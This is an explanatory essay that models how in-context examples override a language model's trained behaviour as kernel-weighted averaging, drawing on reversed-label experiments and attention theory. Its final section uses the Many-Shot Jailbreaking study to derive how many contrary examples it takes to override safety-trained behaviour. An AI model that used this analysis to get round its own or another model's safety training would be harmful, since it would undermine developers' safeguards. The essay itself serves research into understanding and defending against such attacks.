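# When in-context examples override trained behaviour, viewed as kernel estimation

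## In-context examples, trained behaviour and kernel estimates

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour in response to examples in its prompt. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training sets. In-context learning does not change the weights, so the old behaviour returns when the examples are removed. Usually the examples agree with the training and make the model more accurate. Sometimes they conflict with it, and researchers have created such conflicts deliberately to measure how much the examples and the training each affect the model's behaviour.

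Labelling film reviews is a harmless example. A model that normally labels positive reviews POS and negative reviews NEG is given a prompt containing reviews with every label reversed, followed by a new review with no label. How many reversed examples does it take before the model reverses the new label too?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran this test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The table gives the accuracy of four of them on short film reviews, scored against the true labels. There are only two labels, so any answer that doesn't match the true label matches the reversed one.

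| Model | No examples | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 4 reversed | 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (base) | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48.9% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |

The LLaMA model starts to favour the reversed label somewhere between four and eight examples, and at eight it gives that label 62.6% of the time. Gemma-3-4B has barely changed by then. Only two of the eight models fell below 50% on these reviews, and one of them reached just 47.4%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In the last row, Gemma-3-1B guessed when it had no examples, but a single wrongly labelled one raised it to 84%, presumably because the example showed what form an answer should take. The first few examples are therefore hard to count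 as evidence for a rule, since they can affect the model in other ways.

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override what their labels mean, based on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label. The reversal changes every label, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracies are better evidence of whether these models can override what their labels mean.

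Larger models had already gone further. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used 16 examples per class and reversed a growing share of the labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels reversed to 22.5% with all of them reversed, while the GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. Google's PaLM fell to 31%. Its instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, did no better than guessing at reversing their answers, so the kind of training behind a default seems to matter as well as the size of the model. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) studies the same problem in models that read images, using up to 32 examples. It balances the labels in each prompt wherever possible, so that a surplus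 of one label cannot explain a change in the answers.

### How training sets the default

Trained behaviour is what a model does with no examples in its prompt. Pretraining on a large body of text sets much of this behaviour, and fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen dataset then adjusts the weights.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, making those answers more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says it teaches format and the basis of following instructions.

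In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second model that developers fit to people's preferences between answers, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, the check can supply the score.

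Direct preference optimisation uses the same human choices without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes it as one of the standard methods that followed the first wave of human-feedback training.

Any of these methods could in principle also teach a model a reversed rule. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped the Yes and No answers in a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Prompting with examples alone did badly on the swapped version. Fine-tuning did significantly better, especially when the training prompts contained examples.

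Refusal training uses the same methods for requests that a developer wants the model to decline. The model learns to fully answer requests it classifies as safe and to refuse those it classifies as unsafe. In GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as a safety score for the answer multiplied by a helpfulness score. A model trained this way may answer in general terms, or decline and suggest something else, so its trained behaviour is harder to score as a yes or no than a POS or NEG label is.

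### Measuring the switch

A model gives each possible answer a probability *p* between 0 and 1. The log-odds of a behaviour are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence:

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to log-odds of −2.2, 0 and 2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they still show a change from 0.99 to 0.999 that is hardly visible on a plot of probabilities.

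Override is the point at which the behaviour in the examples becomes more probable than the trained behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) places this point at log-odds of 0, which is correct when there are two possible answers. With three, the new answer can overtake the trained one while its probability is still below one half. The paper's experiments include a three-answer task, in which sentences from financial news have rotated positive, neutral and negative labels. Overriding the trained behaviour took substantially more examples in this task than in the paper's tests with yes-or-no questions about personality.

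Accuracy is a coarser measure than probability or log-odds. Krishna Kumar's models always gave their most probable next word, so a reversed label could rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.45, or from −4.6 to −0.2 in log-odds, without changing any answers. Accuracy may therefore fall suddenly even when the reversed label's probability has been rising steadily.

Many studies report the negative log-likelihood instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. An answer with probability 1 has a negative log-likelihood of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Lower means more probable. As examples accumulate, this quantity often falls along a power law:

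*L*(*n*) = *A* · *n*^(−α)

Here *n* is the number of examples, and *A* and α are constants. If *A* = 4 and α = 0.5, the negative log-likelihood *L* is 4 after one example, 2 after four, 1 after sixteen and 0.5 after sixty-four. On ordinary axes, the curve through these points drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where equal ratios take up equal distances, the points form a straight line, because log *L* = log *A* − α log *n*. The line's intercept, which is its level at one example, is log *A*, and its slope is −α.

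The two constants, *A* and α, affect override very differently. In a two-answer task, the example above crosses over when *L* drops below 0.69, at about 33 examples. Halving *A* moves the crossing to about 8 examples, while halving α moves it to about 1,100. A training method that raises the intercept therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by some fixed factor, whereas one that flattens the slope can make override require more examples than any practical prompt can hold. Bigelow and colleagues, who adopt the power law from earlier many-shot measurements, also allow for a floor below which the negative log-likelihood does not fall, in which case only its height above the floor follows the straight line.

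### Attention

In current language models, an example in the prompt can affect an answer further down through attention, the part of the model that moves information between positions in the text.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) introduces attention through a small database of surnames and first names. The surname is the key, the first name is the value, and a search term is the query. An exact search for "Li" returns the one first name filed under "Li". Attention instead compares the query with every key and returns a blend of all the values, giving more weight to those whose keys closely match the query.

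A language model holds a list of numbers for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. It multiplies this list by three learned tables of weights to get the token's query, key and value, which are also lists of numbers. It then updates a position as follows.

1. It multiplies the query at that position with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per key, which is high when the two lists point the same way. The model divides the scores by the square root of the lists' length to keep them in a manageable range.
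2. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This step, the softmax, yields positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

For instance, exponentiating scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A score one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight.

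In the film-review prompt, the relevant position is the last one, where the label is missing. If its query resembles the keys at the labels of similar earlier reviews, those labels dominate the blend. This picture is simplified, because a real model runs many such operations in parallel and stacks them in dozens of layers. Zhang and colleagues also caution that reading a large weight as a sign of relevance is only an intuition.

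### The Nadaraya–Watson estimate

Statisticians had a similar recipe long before there were language models. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed estimating an unknown answer by averaging known answers, with more weight on those from similar cases:

*y*(*x*) = Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ / Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

The *x*ᵢ are the inputs with known answers *y*ᵢ, and *x* is the new input. *K* is the kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and dividing by the sum of the scores makes the weights add up to 1. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, *K* = exp(−*d*²/2*h*²), where *d* is the distance between the two inputs and *h* is the bandwidth, which sets how far away an example can be and still get substantial weight. The estimate needs no training. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard attention takes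 exactly this form, with a Gaussian kernel, when all query and key vectors have the same magnitude.

Three reviews are enough to calculate the estimate by hand. Suppose each review's tone is scored with a single number, with 0 for glowing praise and higher numbers for harsher reviews. The new review is at 0. The prompt contains a warm review at 1 labelled NEG, a cool one at 2 labelled POS and a savage one at 3 labelled POS, so all three labels are reversed. Let *y* be 1 for NEG and 0 for POS, so that the estimate is the weight on NEG, the reversed answer for a glowing review.

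| Example | Label shown | *y* | *K* with *h* = 1 | Share | *K* with *h* = 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, at 1 | NEG | 1 | 0.607 | 0.81 | 0.946 | 0.40 |
| Cool, at 2 | POS | 0 | 0.135 | 0.18 | 0.801 | 0.34 |
| Savage, at 3 | POS | 0 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.607 | 0.26 |

With the narrow bandwidth, the estimate is 0.607 / 0.753 = 0.81, so the answer is NEG. The nearest example carries most of the weight, and the answer follows its reversed label. With the wide bandwidth, the estimate is 0.946 / 2.353 = 0.40, so the answer is POS. This is the correct label, but not because of trained behaviour. The wide kernel barely distinguishes praise from blame, and the prompt contains two POS labels and one NEG. As the bandwidth grows without limit, the estimate approaches one third, the share of NEG labels. In a prompt with equal numbers of each label, it would approach one half for every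 review, which is equivalent to guessing. The GPT-3 models in the test by Wei and colleagues scored at about the level of guessing, though many other failures would produce the same score.

The formula cannot predict override because it contains only the examples. With no examples it gives zero divided by zero, whereas a real model still gives its trained answer. Copying each of the three reviews a hundred times also leaves both estimates unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. New examples can shift the estimate if they are more similar to the request. An obvious repair is to add trained behaviour to the average as one more entry, with its own weight that the examples have to exceed. The question is whether the repaired formula can predict when a model will switch from the number of examples and their similarity to the request.

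Two rival accounts explain the switch without assuming that the model averages over similar examples. In the first, which Bigelow and colleagues defend, the model treats the examples as evidence and updates its probabilities for which task or persona the prompt calls for. In the second, the model condenses the examples into an internal summary of the task, or into the equivalent of a small change to its weights, and applies the result to the next request.

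## Attention as a similarity-weighted average of examples

The match that Santos and colleagues found between attention and the Nadaraya–Watson estimate depends on the magnitudes of the queries and keys. We can see why by rewriting attention's dot products in terms of the distances that a Gaussian kernel uses.

### From products to distances

Let *q* be the query, *k*ᵢ the key of example *i*, and *D* the number of entries in each list. The squared distance between query and key is

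‖*q* − *k*ᵢ‖² = ‖*q*‖² + ‖*k*ᵢ‖² − 2 *q*·*k*ᵢ

where ‖*q*‖ is the query's magnitude and *q*·*k*ᵢ is the sum of products that attention uses as its score. Solving for the score, dividing by √*D* and exponentiating gives the weight of example *i* before the softmax divides by the total:

exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*D*) = exp(‖*q*‖² / 2√*D*) · exp(‖*k*ᵢ‖² / 2√*D*) · exp(−‖*q* − *k*ᵢ‖² / 2√*D*)

The factor that contains only the query is the same for every example, so it cancels in the division. The factor that contains only the key cancels too if all the keys have the same magnitude. That leaves a Gaussian kernel with *h*² = √*D*.

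Attention no longer matches a Gaussian kernel when the keys differ in magnitude. For example, a query at (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with both a key at (1, 0) and a key at (1, 1.73), so attention weights the two examples equally. A Gaussian kernel would favour the first, because the second key, which is twice as long, lies 1.73 away from the query. Relative to that kernel, attention favours examples with longer keys by the same factor for every query.

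In *Test-time regression*, Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) derive attention using weighted least squares. They find the single value *m* that minimises Σ *K*(*q*, *k*ᵢ)(*v*ᵢ − *m*)², where *v*ᵢ is the value of example *i* and *K* gives more weight to errors on examples near the query. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average. They scale queries and keys to magnitude 1 to obtain the Gaussian form, which some developers already do because it stabilises the training of large models. Fitting a sloping line instead of a constant would also account for how the keys lie around the query, but it takes too much computation for all but the smallest problems.

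In one experiment, a 256-step sequence changes behaviour a quarter of the way through. Softmax attention with no trained weights adapts quickly, because the old keys differ from the new ones and so receive little weight. Ordinary least squares, which counts all steps equally, keeps making large errors. The advantage depends on the old inputs being different from the new ones. If the later reviews in a prompt resemble the earlier ones but have the opposite labels, a kernel still gives weight to the earlier ones and averages the two sets of labels.

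The magnitudes also set the bandwidth. For vectors with 64 entries and magnitude 1, the closest possible key gets only 1.28 times the weight of the most distant one, so the result is nearly a plain average. At magnitude 8, the ratio is almost nine million. Training can therefore narrow the kernel just by increasing the vectors' magnitude.

This algebra applies to any attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer), even one that only matches brackets. For a head to average in-context examples, its keys have to describe the examples' inputs and its values have to carry their answers. Similarity in attention can also be asymmetric, because the model makes queries and keys with different tables of weights, so two reviews may get a different score if they swap roles. *KernelICL*, the method in *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, uses the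 same weights for both and replaces the last stage of a model for tabular data with an explicit kernel average. That model is a kernel estimator by design, whereas a language model would have to become one through training.

### How training sets the bandwidth

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, work out what a single softmax head learns if it trains only on prompts full of examples. Each prompt contains *n* inputs with noisy numerical answers from a hidden function, followed by a new input. The function changes from prompt to prompt, but the noise variance σ² stays the same, and so does the maximum steepness *L*, the most the answer can change per unit of distance. The researchers show that minimising the squared error over such prompts amounts to choosing the bandwidth of a Nadaraya–Watson estimator.

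A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the inputs spread evenly over *d* dimensions and the head averages every example within a distance *r* of the new input. About *n* · *r*^*d* examples fall inside this window, in suitable units, and the squared error is at most roughly

*L*²*r*² + σ² / (*n* · *r*^*d*)

The left-hand term is the squared bias, which comes from using answers that belong to other inputs. The right-hand term is the variance, the noise that survives averaging. A wider window raises the bias and lowers the variance, and the total is smallest at

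*r* = (*d*σ² / 2*L*²*n*)^(1/(*d*+2))

With one dimension and *L* and σ both equal to 1, the best radius is 0.5 for 4 examples and 0.25 for 32. With 4 examples, doubling the steepness *L* shrinks the best radius from 0.5 to 0.31.

Collins and colleagues prove that the trained head follows this pattern, with a narrower window for steeper functions and a wider one for noisier answers. The best head averages all the examples equally if every function in training is constant, and uses only the nearest example if the functions change very rapidly. When the answers depend linearly on a few directions in the input, the head also learns to discard the other directions before comparing inputs. A trained head handles new functions of similar steepness, but it does worse on functions that differ only in steepness.

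Training would then determine how far a reversed label's influence extends. In the earlier three-review example, the same prompt gave NEG with a narrow bandwidth and POS with a wide one, so two models could respond differently to identical examples only because they had trained on different tasks. However, the proof covers one head trained on numerical prompts. Language models have many heads, which could each learn a different bandwidth, and they train mostly on ordinary text, where no property as simple as a shared steepness is known to hold.

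### Error rates and longer prompts

With the best radius, the total error falls as *n*^(−2/(2+*d*)). Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, prove this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a transformer with several layers. (A transformer is the attention-based network that current language models use.) Their inputs may have a large number *D* of coordinates but must lie on a smooth surface with only *d* dimensions. Places on a globe, for instance, have three coordinates in space but lie on a two-dimensional surface.

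On logarithmic axes, the rate is a straight line whose slope depends on *d*. Halving the squared error takes 4 times as many examples when *d* is 2 and 64 times as many when *d* is 10. A kernel account could therefore predict slow learning from varied inputs and fast learning from inputs that differ in only a few ways. However, this prediction is about squared error on numerical answers, while many-shot studies usually measure negative log-likelihood.

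The proof starts by constructing a five-layer transformer that computes the Gaussian estimate exactly. The early layers compute the squared distance from the new input to each example, and the last layer applies a softmax to those distances and averages the answers. This shows that a transformer can do kernel regression, but not that training will produce one that does. The construction is also very wide, with *n* × *D* heads per layer, or 3,200 for 32 examples with 100 coordinates each. Another term in the error bound, which covers training, shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks and grows with prompt length, so longer prompts need many more tasks before the kernel rate applies.

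In two dimensions, the kernel part of the bound is *n*^(−1/2) times (log *n*)^4, and the logarithmic factor keeps this product rising until about 3,000 examples. In ten dimensions it would keep rising far beyond the length of any possible prompt. Because the answers in this setting are free of noise, copying the nearest example's answer would give an error of about *n*^(−2/*d*), which falls faster than the kernel rate. The bound is therefore no evidence that averaging is the best a model could do with noise-free answers.

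Shen and colleagues also trained transformers on 50,000 functions on a sphere and compared the attention weights in the last layer with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 with 4 examples in the prompt, 0.75 with 8, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32. The value for 4 examples is the least informative, since four points often correlate by chance, and 412 of the 5,000 test prompts of that length had no positive correlation. Part of the later decline may come from using the same bandwidth for every prompt length, since in theory the bandwidth should shrink as the number of examples grows.

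A small check on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, adds little evidence. The researchers sorted one head's attention weights from highest to lowest on five sentences and saw a kernel-shaped curve, but any numbers sorted this way give a falling curve.

### Kernels fitted to language models

Better evidence comes from models trained only on ordinary data. In *Density Estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Sarfati and colleagues (2025) gave such models a comma-separated list of up to 200 two-digit numbers, drawn at random from a hidden distribution, with no instructions. After each number, they read off the probability the model gave to every possible next number. The predictions were close to uniform before the model saw any data, and gradually approached the hidden distribution as it saw more numbers.

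The researchers then tried to reproduce each prediction with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every number seen so far and averages the bumps:

*p*(*x*) = (1/*nh*) Σ *K*ₛ((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*)

Here *h* is the bandwidth and *s* sets the bump's shape. The bump is Gaussian at *s* = 2, has a sharper peak and longer tails at *s* = 1, and becomes a flat block as *s* grows without limit. These two parameters captured most, but not all, of the behaviour of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and the same method worked well on Gemma and Mistral models.

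The researchers fitted the two parameters, *h* and *s*, again at every prompt length, so a run of 200 numbers uses 400 fitted values. Each pair still has to match a distribution over 100 possible numbers, so a good fit is far from guaranteed. A Bayesian histogram is a useful control. It starts every count at one and adds one each time a number appears, so its initial uniform guess weighs as much as 100 observations. The same fitting procedure failed badly on the histogram, so the test can distinguish between some methods.

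The fitted kernels differed from textbook kernels. In standard theory, the bandwidth shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/5), or by a factor of 1.8 between 10 and 200 numbers, but LLaMA-2's shrank much faster. On a narrow Gaussian target, the 13-billion-weight model's shape parameter *s* rose from about 0.1 to about 1. A kernel with *s* = 0.1 has a very sharp peak and extremely long tails, which spread some probability over the whole range. Those tails may act as an initial guess, which the formula otherwise lacks.

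Liu and colleagues suggest an extension of the induction head, a known circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Their version would also raise the probability of similar continuations, over a range that narrows as the prompt grows. They did not look for such a circuit inside the models. Their task has no separate inputs and answers, and no strong trained behaviour for the examples to overcome. The results support the idea that models smooth over what they have seen, with a bandwidth that depends on *n*. Predicting override would require knowing that dependence in advance, rather than fitting the bandwidth afterwards at each length.

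### Bayesian prediction with many examples

*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) connects kernels to language through a mathematical model of pretraining text, in which text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, one per task. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unseen states and produces a token at each step. Text from different tasks differs enough for a reader to tell the tasks apart. The examples in the prompt are independent samples from one task, and the separator between two examples starts a fresh draw.

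The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which has this whole mixture as its prior and updates its probabilities on the prompt. As examples accumulate, its prediction approaches a Nadaraya–Watson estimate in which each known answer is a list with a 1 for the answer shown and 0 for every other token. The kernel *K* represents each input as a matrix that records how the input changes the probabilities of the hidden states. It rescales the entries of two such matrices by how they vary in pretraining text, then multiplies them together.

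The proof has two steps. The evidence against the wrong tasks piles up exponentially fast, so the predictor soon settles on one task. The weighted average of the labels then converges on that task's answers, as any average of independent samples does. Two errors remain:

error ≤ η²ε + √(ln(4*m*/δ) / 2*n*)

The mismatch term, η²ε, depends on how far the task's text differs from pretraining text as a whole (ε) and on the size of the matrices (η), so adding examples does not reduce it. The sampling term shrinks as the number of examples (*n*) grows, and also depends on the vocabulary size (*m*) and the chance that the bound fails (δ). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 5% chance of failure, it is 0.87 with 10 examples, 0.28 with 100 and 0.09 with 1,000. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a prompt with ten examples.

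Even these figures are optimistic. The proof assumes that each weighted label lies within a range of width 1, but the theorem's assumptions do not limit the kernel enough to guarantee this. The proof also bounds a plain average of the weighted labels, whereas the theorem divides by the sum of the kernel scores. The two agree when the scores average 1. The proof's equations imply that they do for very long prompts, but for short prompts the average can be far from 1.

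The theorem's kernel also differs from attention's because it can be negative. Suppose three examples score 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, and only the first has the label NEG. The scores add up to 1, so the estimated probability of NEG is 1.2, which is impossible. Softmax weights are always positive, so attention cannot produce such an estimate, but it also cannot reproduce the theorem's formula when some scores are negative. Han and colleagues describe the correspondence as a loose analogy.

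They argue that a language model has a practical reason to use the kernel form. Exact inference would multiply a chain of matrices that gets longer with the prompt, but a model has a fixed number of layers. A kernel average needs only one attention layer once the inputs have been compared. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the matrices can be multiplied in pairs, and the results in pairs again, so a chain of 2,000 takes only 11 rounds.

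For reversed labels, the theorem's most important condition is that the prompt's task was among the pretraining tasks. A task such as "label reviews backwards" may be very rare in the pretraining data or missing from it. Even if it is present, the theorem describes the predictor after the examples have made the other tasks, including the usual labelling, very unlikely. Override happens earlier, while both the usual and reversed labellings are still plausible, and there the formula leaves out the starting probabilities that determine the outcome.

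### Single heads in GPT-J-6B

Han and colleagues tested the analogy on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads (28 layers of 16). When the model was about to answer, much of its attention went to the start of the prompt and the end of the new input, but a noticeable part went to the labels of the examples, which are the values a kernel average would have to combine.

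They then tried to reconstruct the model's answers from one head at a time. For each example, they used the head's highest attention weight anywhere in that example as the kernel score. They added up the scores for each label and chose the label with the largest total. The table shows how often the chosen label matched the model's answer, and how often the model and the best head matched the true labels.

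| Task | Match, best head for the task | Match, best head overall | Model's accuracy | Accuracy, best head for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86.4% | 81.7% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 83.6% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Hateful tweets | 76.8% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 56.0% |
| Ironic tweets | 73.2% | 64.2% | 51.9% | 58.4% |
| Offensive tweets | 76.8% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
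| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 62.8% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 97.4% |

Some of these numbers cannot be right. On the sentence pairs, a head with 97.4% accuracy could match a model with 38.3% accuracy at most 40.9% of the time, yet the reported match is 62.8%. All four results for the heads are the same on hateful tweets as on offensive tweets, which suggests a copying error. The paper's text also gives the model 89.6% accuracy on SST-2, and it reports that a head has 86.4% accuracy against the true labels and matches the model 89.2% of the time. The broad finding on film reviews holds with either version of the figures.

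Choosing the best of 448 heads inflates the result, but chance alone cannot explain it. If every head's predictions were random on the 872 sentences in SST-2's validation set, the best head would match the model about 55% of the time. The result on tweets is less convincing because the model performed close to chance there, and a label average favours whichever label is more common in the prompt. If the model also favoured that label, the two would often agree even without comparing any inputs.

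A match also doesn't show whether the heads produce the answer or reflect one already computed. The most successful heads were in the later-middle layers, roughly 16 to 21, and earlier layers may already have computed an answer by then. A head that attended to labels agreeing with that answer would reconstruct the output very well, even though its averaging hadn't produced the answer. Separating these explanations would require disabling the heads or altering their weights and checking whether the answers changed. The tests also used the normal labels, so trained behaviour and a good average of the examples would usually give the same answer. Reversed labels would have made the two answers differ.

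To study what the heads compare, Han and colleagues ran the model on each input alone and called two inputs similar if it predicted similar next tokens for both. Attention correlated only weakly with this measure, but the correlation was strongest in the heads that were good at reconstruction. A linear fit could also recover the model's standalone prediction for an input from the keys near its label, and the label itself from the values. The keys and values therefore contain the information that a kernel average needs, though the model may not use it that way.

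If heads compare inputs by the model's own predictions, trained behaviour is already part of the kernel. Two glowing reviews would be close because the model normally continues them in similar ways, so reversing the label of one would strongly affect the model's prediction for the other. Training would therefore help the reversed rule spread across the inputs it had taught the model to group together.

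Even a perfect head would do only part of the calculation, because the model adds its output to that of the other heads in the layer and later layers transform the sum. Trained behaviour can enter at any of these points. Han and colleagues also concede that they cannot explain why models often tolerate random labels, or why the order of the examples matters. A sum is the same in any order, so a kernel that compares only the inputs cannot produce an order effect. A kernel that also took account of position could produce one, but it would need another bandwidth to set how quickly an example's influence fades with distance in the prompt. The journal version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has a more modest title, which presents kernel regression as a perspective on in-context learning.

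## Where trained behaviour enters the estimate, and what follows

The plain Nadaraya–Watson formula has no term for trained behaviour, so a single example would decide every answer. Its weight would be divided by itself, giving 1 however little the example resembled the request. One positive review labelled NEG would make every later review NEG, and accuracy on a balanced test set would drop to 50%. In Krishna Kumar's test, one review with a reversed label lowered the LLaMA model's accuracy by only 12 percentage points.

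If every answer in the prompt is NEG, the estimate is NEG whichever kernel is used, because a kernel only divides the weight among those answers. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention can use the answers to learn its measure of similarity, whereas the classical estimator uses only the distance between inputs. A kernel learned this way still only divides the weight among the answers in the prompt.

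Statisticians have a standard repair. *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* (2026) gives the estimator a prior guess *m*₀(*x*) for each input, with its own weight *w*₀(*x*). The estimate becomes

*y*(*x*) = ( *w*₀(*x*) *m*₀(*x*) + Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ ) / ( *w*₀(*x*) + Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) )

With no examples, the estimate equals the prior guess. As similar examples accumulate, it moves towards their average. To apply the repair to a language model, we need something in the model that could supply the extra entry.

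### The start-of-sequence token

*Many Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), which studies how safety-trained models respond to long runs of contrary examples, suggests a candidate for where trained behaviour enters the estimate. Its Appendix G assumes that one attention head carries everything the model takes from the examples to the final question. The head also attends to the start-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the rest of the text.

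Suppose the head gives this token a score of *a*₀ and each of the *n* examples a score of *a*₁. With *c* = exp(*a*₀ − *a*₁), the softmax weights are

start token: *c* / (*n* + *c*)  all examples together: *n* / (*n* + *c*)

A start token that scores 3.9 points higher than an example has *c* = 50. It keeps 91% of the weight with 5 examples, 50% with 50 and 9% with 500. The constant *c* is thus a prior weight counted in examples. The head's output is

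*h*ₙ = *c*/(*n* + *c*) · *v*₀ + *n*/(*n* + *c*) · (average of *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ)

where *v*₀ is the value at the start token and *v*ᵢ the value at example *i*.

The model can't store its trained behaviour in *v*₀. Each token in these models attends only to itself and to earlier text, so the first token has the same value in every prompt and can't encode POS for one review and NEG for another. The trained answer has to come from the rest of the model, which processes the request together with *h*ₙ. Attention to the start token matters because it leaves that processing mostly unchanged.

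Measurements on real models fit this reading. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the start token receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to the 405-billion-weight Llama model. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that detects apostrophes. When there are none, it attends to the start token, whose value vector is the smallest, so the head adds almost nothing. Removing the start token from Gemma 7B made the model's internal state much more sensitive to a one-word change, such as "greatest" to "best". The 80% figure isn't an estimate of *c*, because it is an average over many heads, and much of it probably comes from heads that are inactive in that prompt.

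### Two rates of convergence

Anil and colleagues write the probability of the behaviour in the examples as *f*(*x* + *h*ₙ), where *x* is the model's representation of the final question and *f* stands for all the later layers. Near the limit they approximate *f* by a straight line, so a small gap between *h*ₙ and its limit produces a proportional gap in probability:

*f*ₙ(*x*) ≈ *f*∞(*x*) + *C* · *n*^(−α)

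The exponent α depends on how much the examples differ. If they are identical, every *v*ᵢ equals the same vector *v*, and the only gap comes from the start token. This gap is *c*/(*n* + *c*) times the difference between *v*₀ and *v*, so it shrinks as 1/*n* once *n* is much larger than *c*.

Varied examples add noise. In a prompt that pairs objects with their colours, the example "blood: red" partly conveys "name the colour" and partly "say red". The colour-specific parts differ between examples, and their average shrinks only as 1/√*n*. For large *n* this average is larger than the start token's contribution, so α = 1/2 and halving the gap takes four times as many examples.

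The "large" *n* may need to be very large, which the appendix doesn't discuss. If *v*₀ lies about as far from *v* as a typical example does, the start token's part of the gap is proportional to *c*/(*n* + *c*) and the noise to √*n*/(*n* + *c*). The two are equal at *n* = *c*², so with *c* = 50 the start token would contribute more than the noise up to 2,500 examples. The noise is also as likely to raise the probability as to lower it, so averaging over many prompts cancels it to first order and leaves an effect of order 1/*n*. The square-root rate therefore describes the deviation for a single prompt, while the average curves that most studies report should approach their limit at the faster 1/*n* rate.

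### The override formula

Appendix G deals in hidden vectors. To get a number of examples at which the model switches, we can average probabilities instead, which is an additional assumption and not part of the paper. Let *p*₀ be the trained probability of the behaviour, with weight *c*. Let each of *n* examples show the behaviour with probability 1 and weight κ, its similarity to the request. Then

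*p* = ( *c* *p*₀ + κ*n* ) / ( *c* + κ*n* )

For two possible answers, override happens at *p* = 1/2. Multiplying out gives 2*c* *p*₀ + 2κ*n* = *c* + κ*n*, and so

*n*\* = *c*(1 − 2*p*₀) / κ

In Appendix G, all examples have the same score, so κ = 1. An example whose attention score is 2.3 points lower has κ = 0.1. The table uses *p*₀ = 0.001 and *c* = 50, both chosen for illustration.

| Examples | *p* with κ = 1 | *p* with κ = 0.1 |
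|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Override takes 50 close examples or 499 distant ones. The first example raises the probability the most and each later one adds less, so there is no tipping point. Resistance to override comes almost entirely from *c*, and *p*₀ has little effect. Lowering *p*₀ from 0.1 to one in a million raises the number of examples needed only from 40 to 50.

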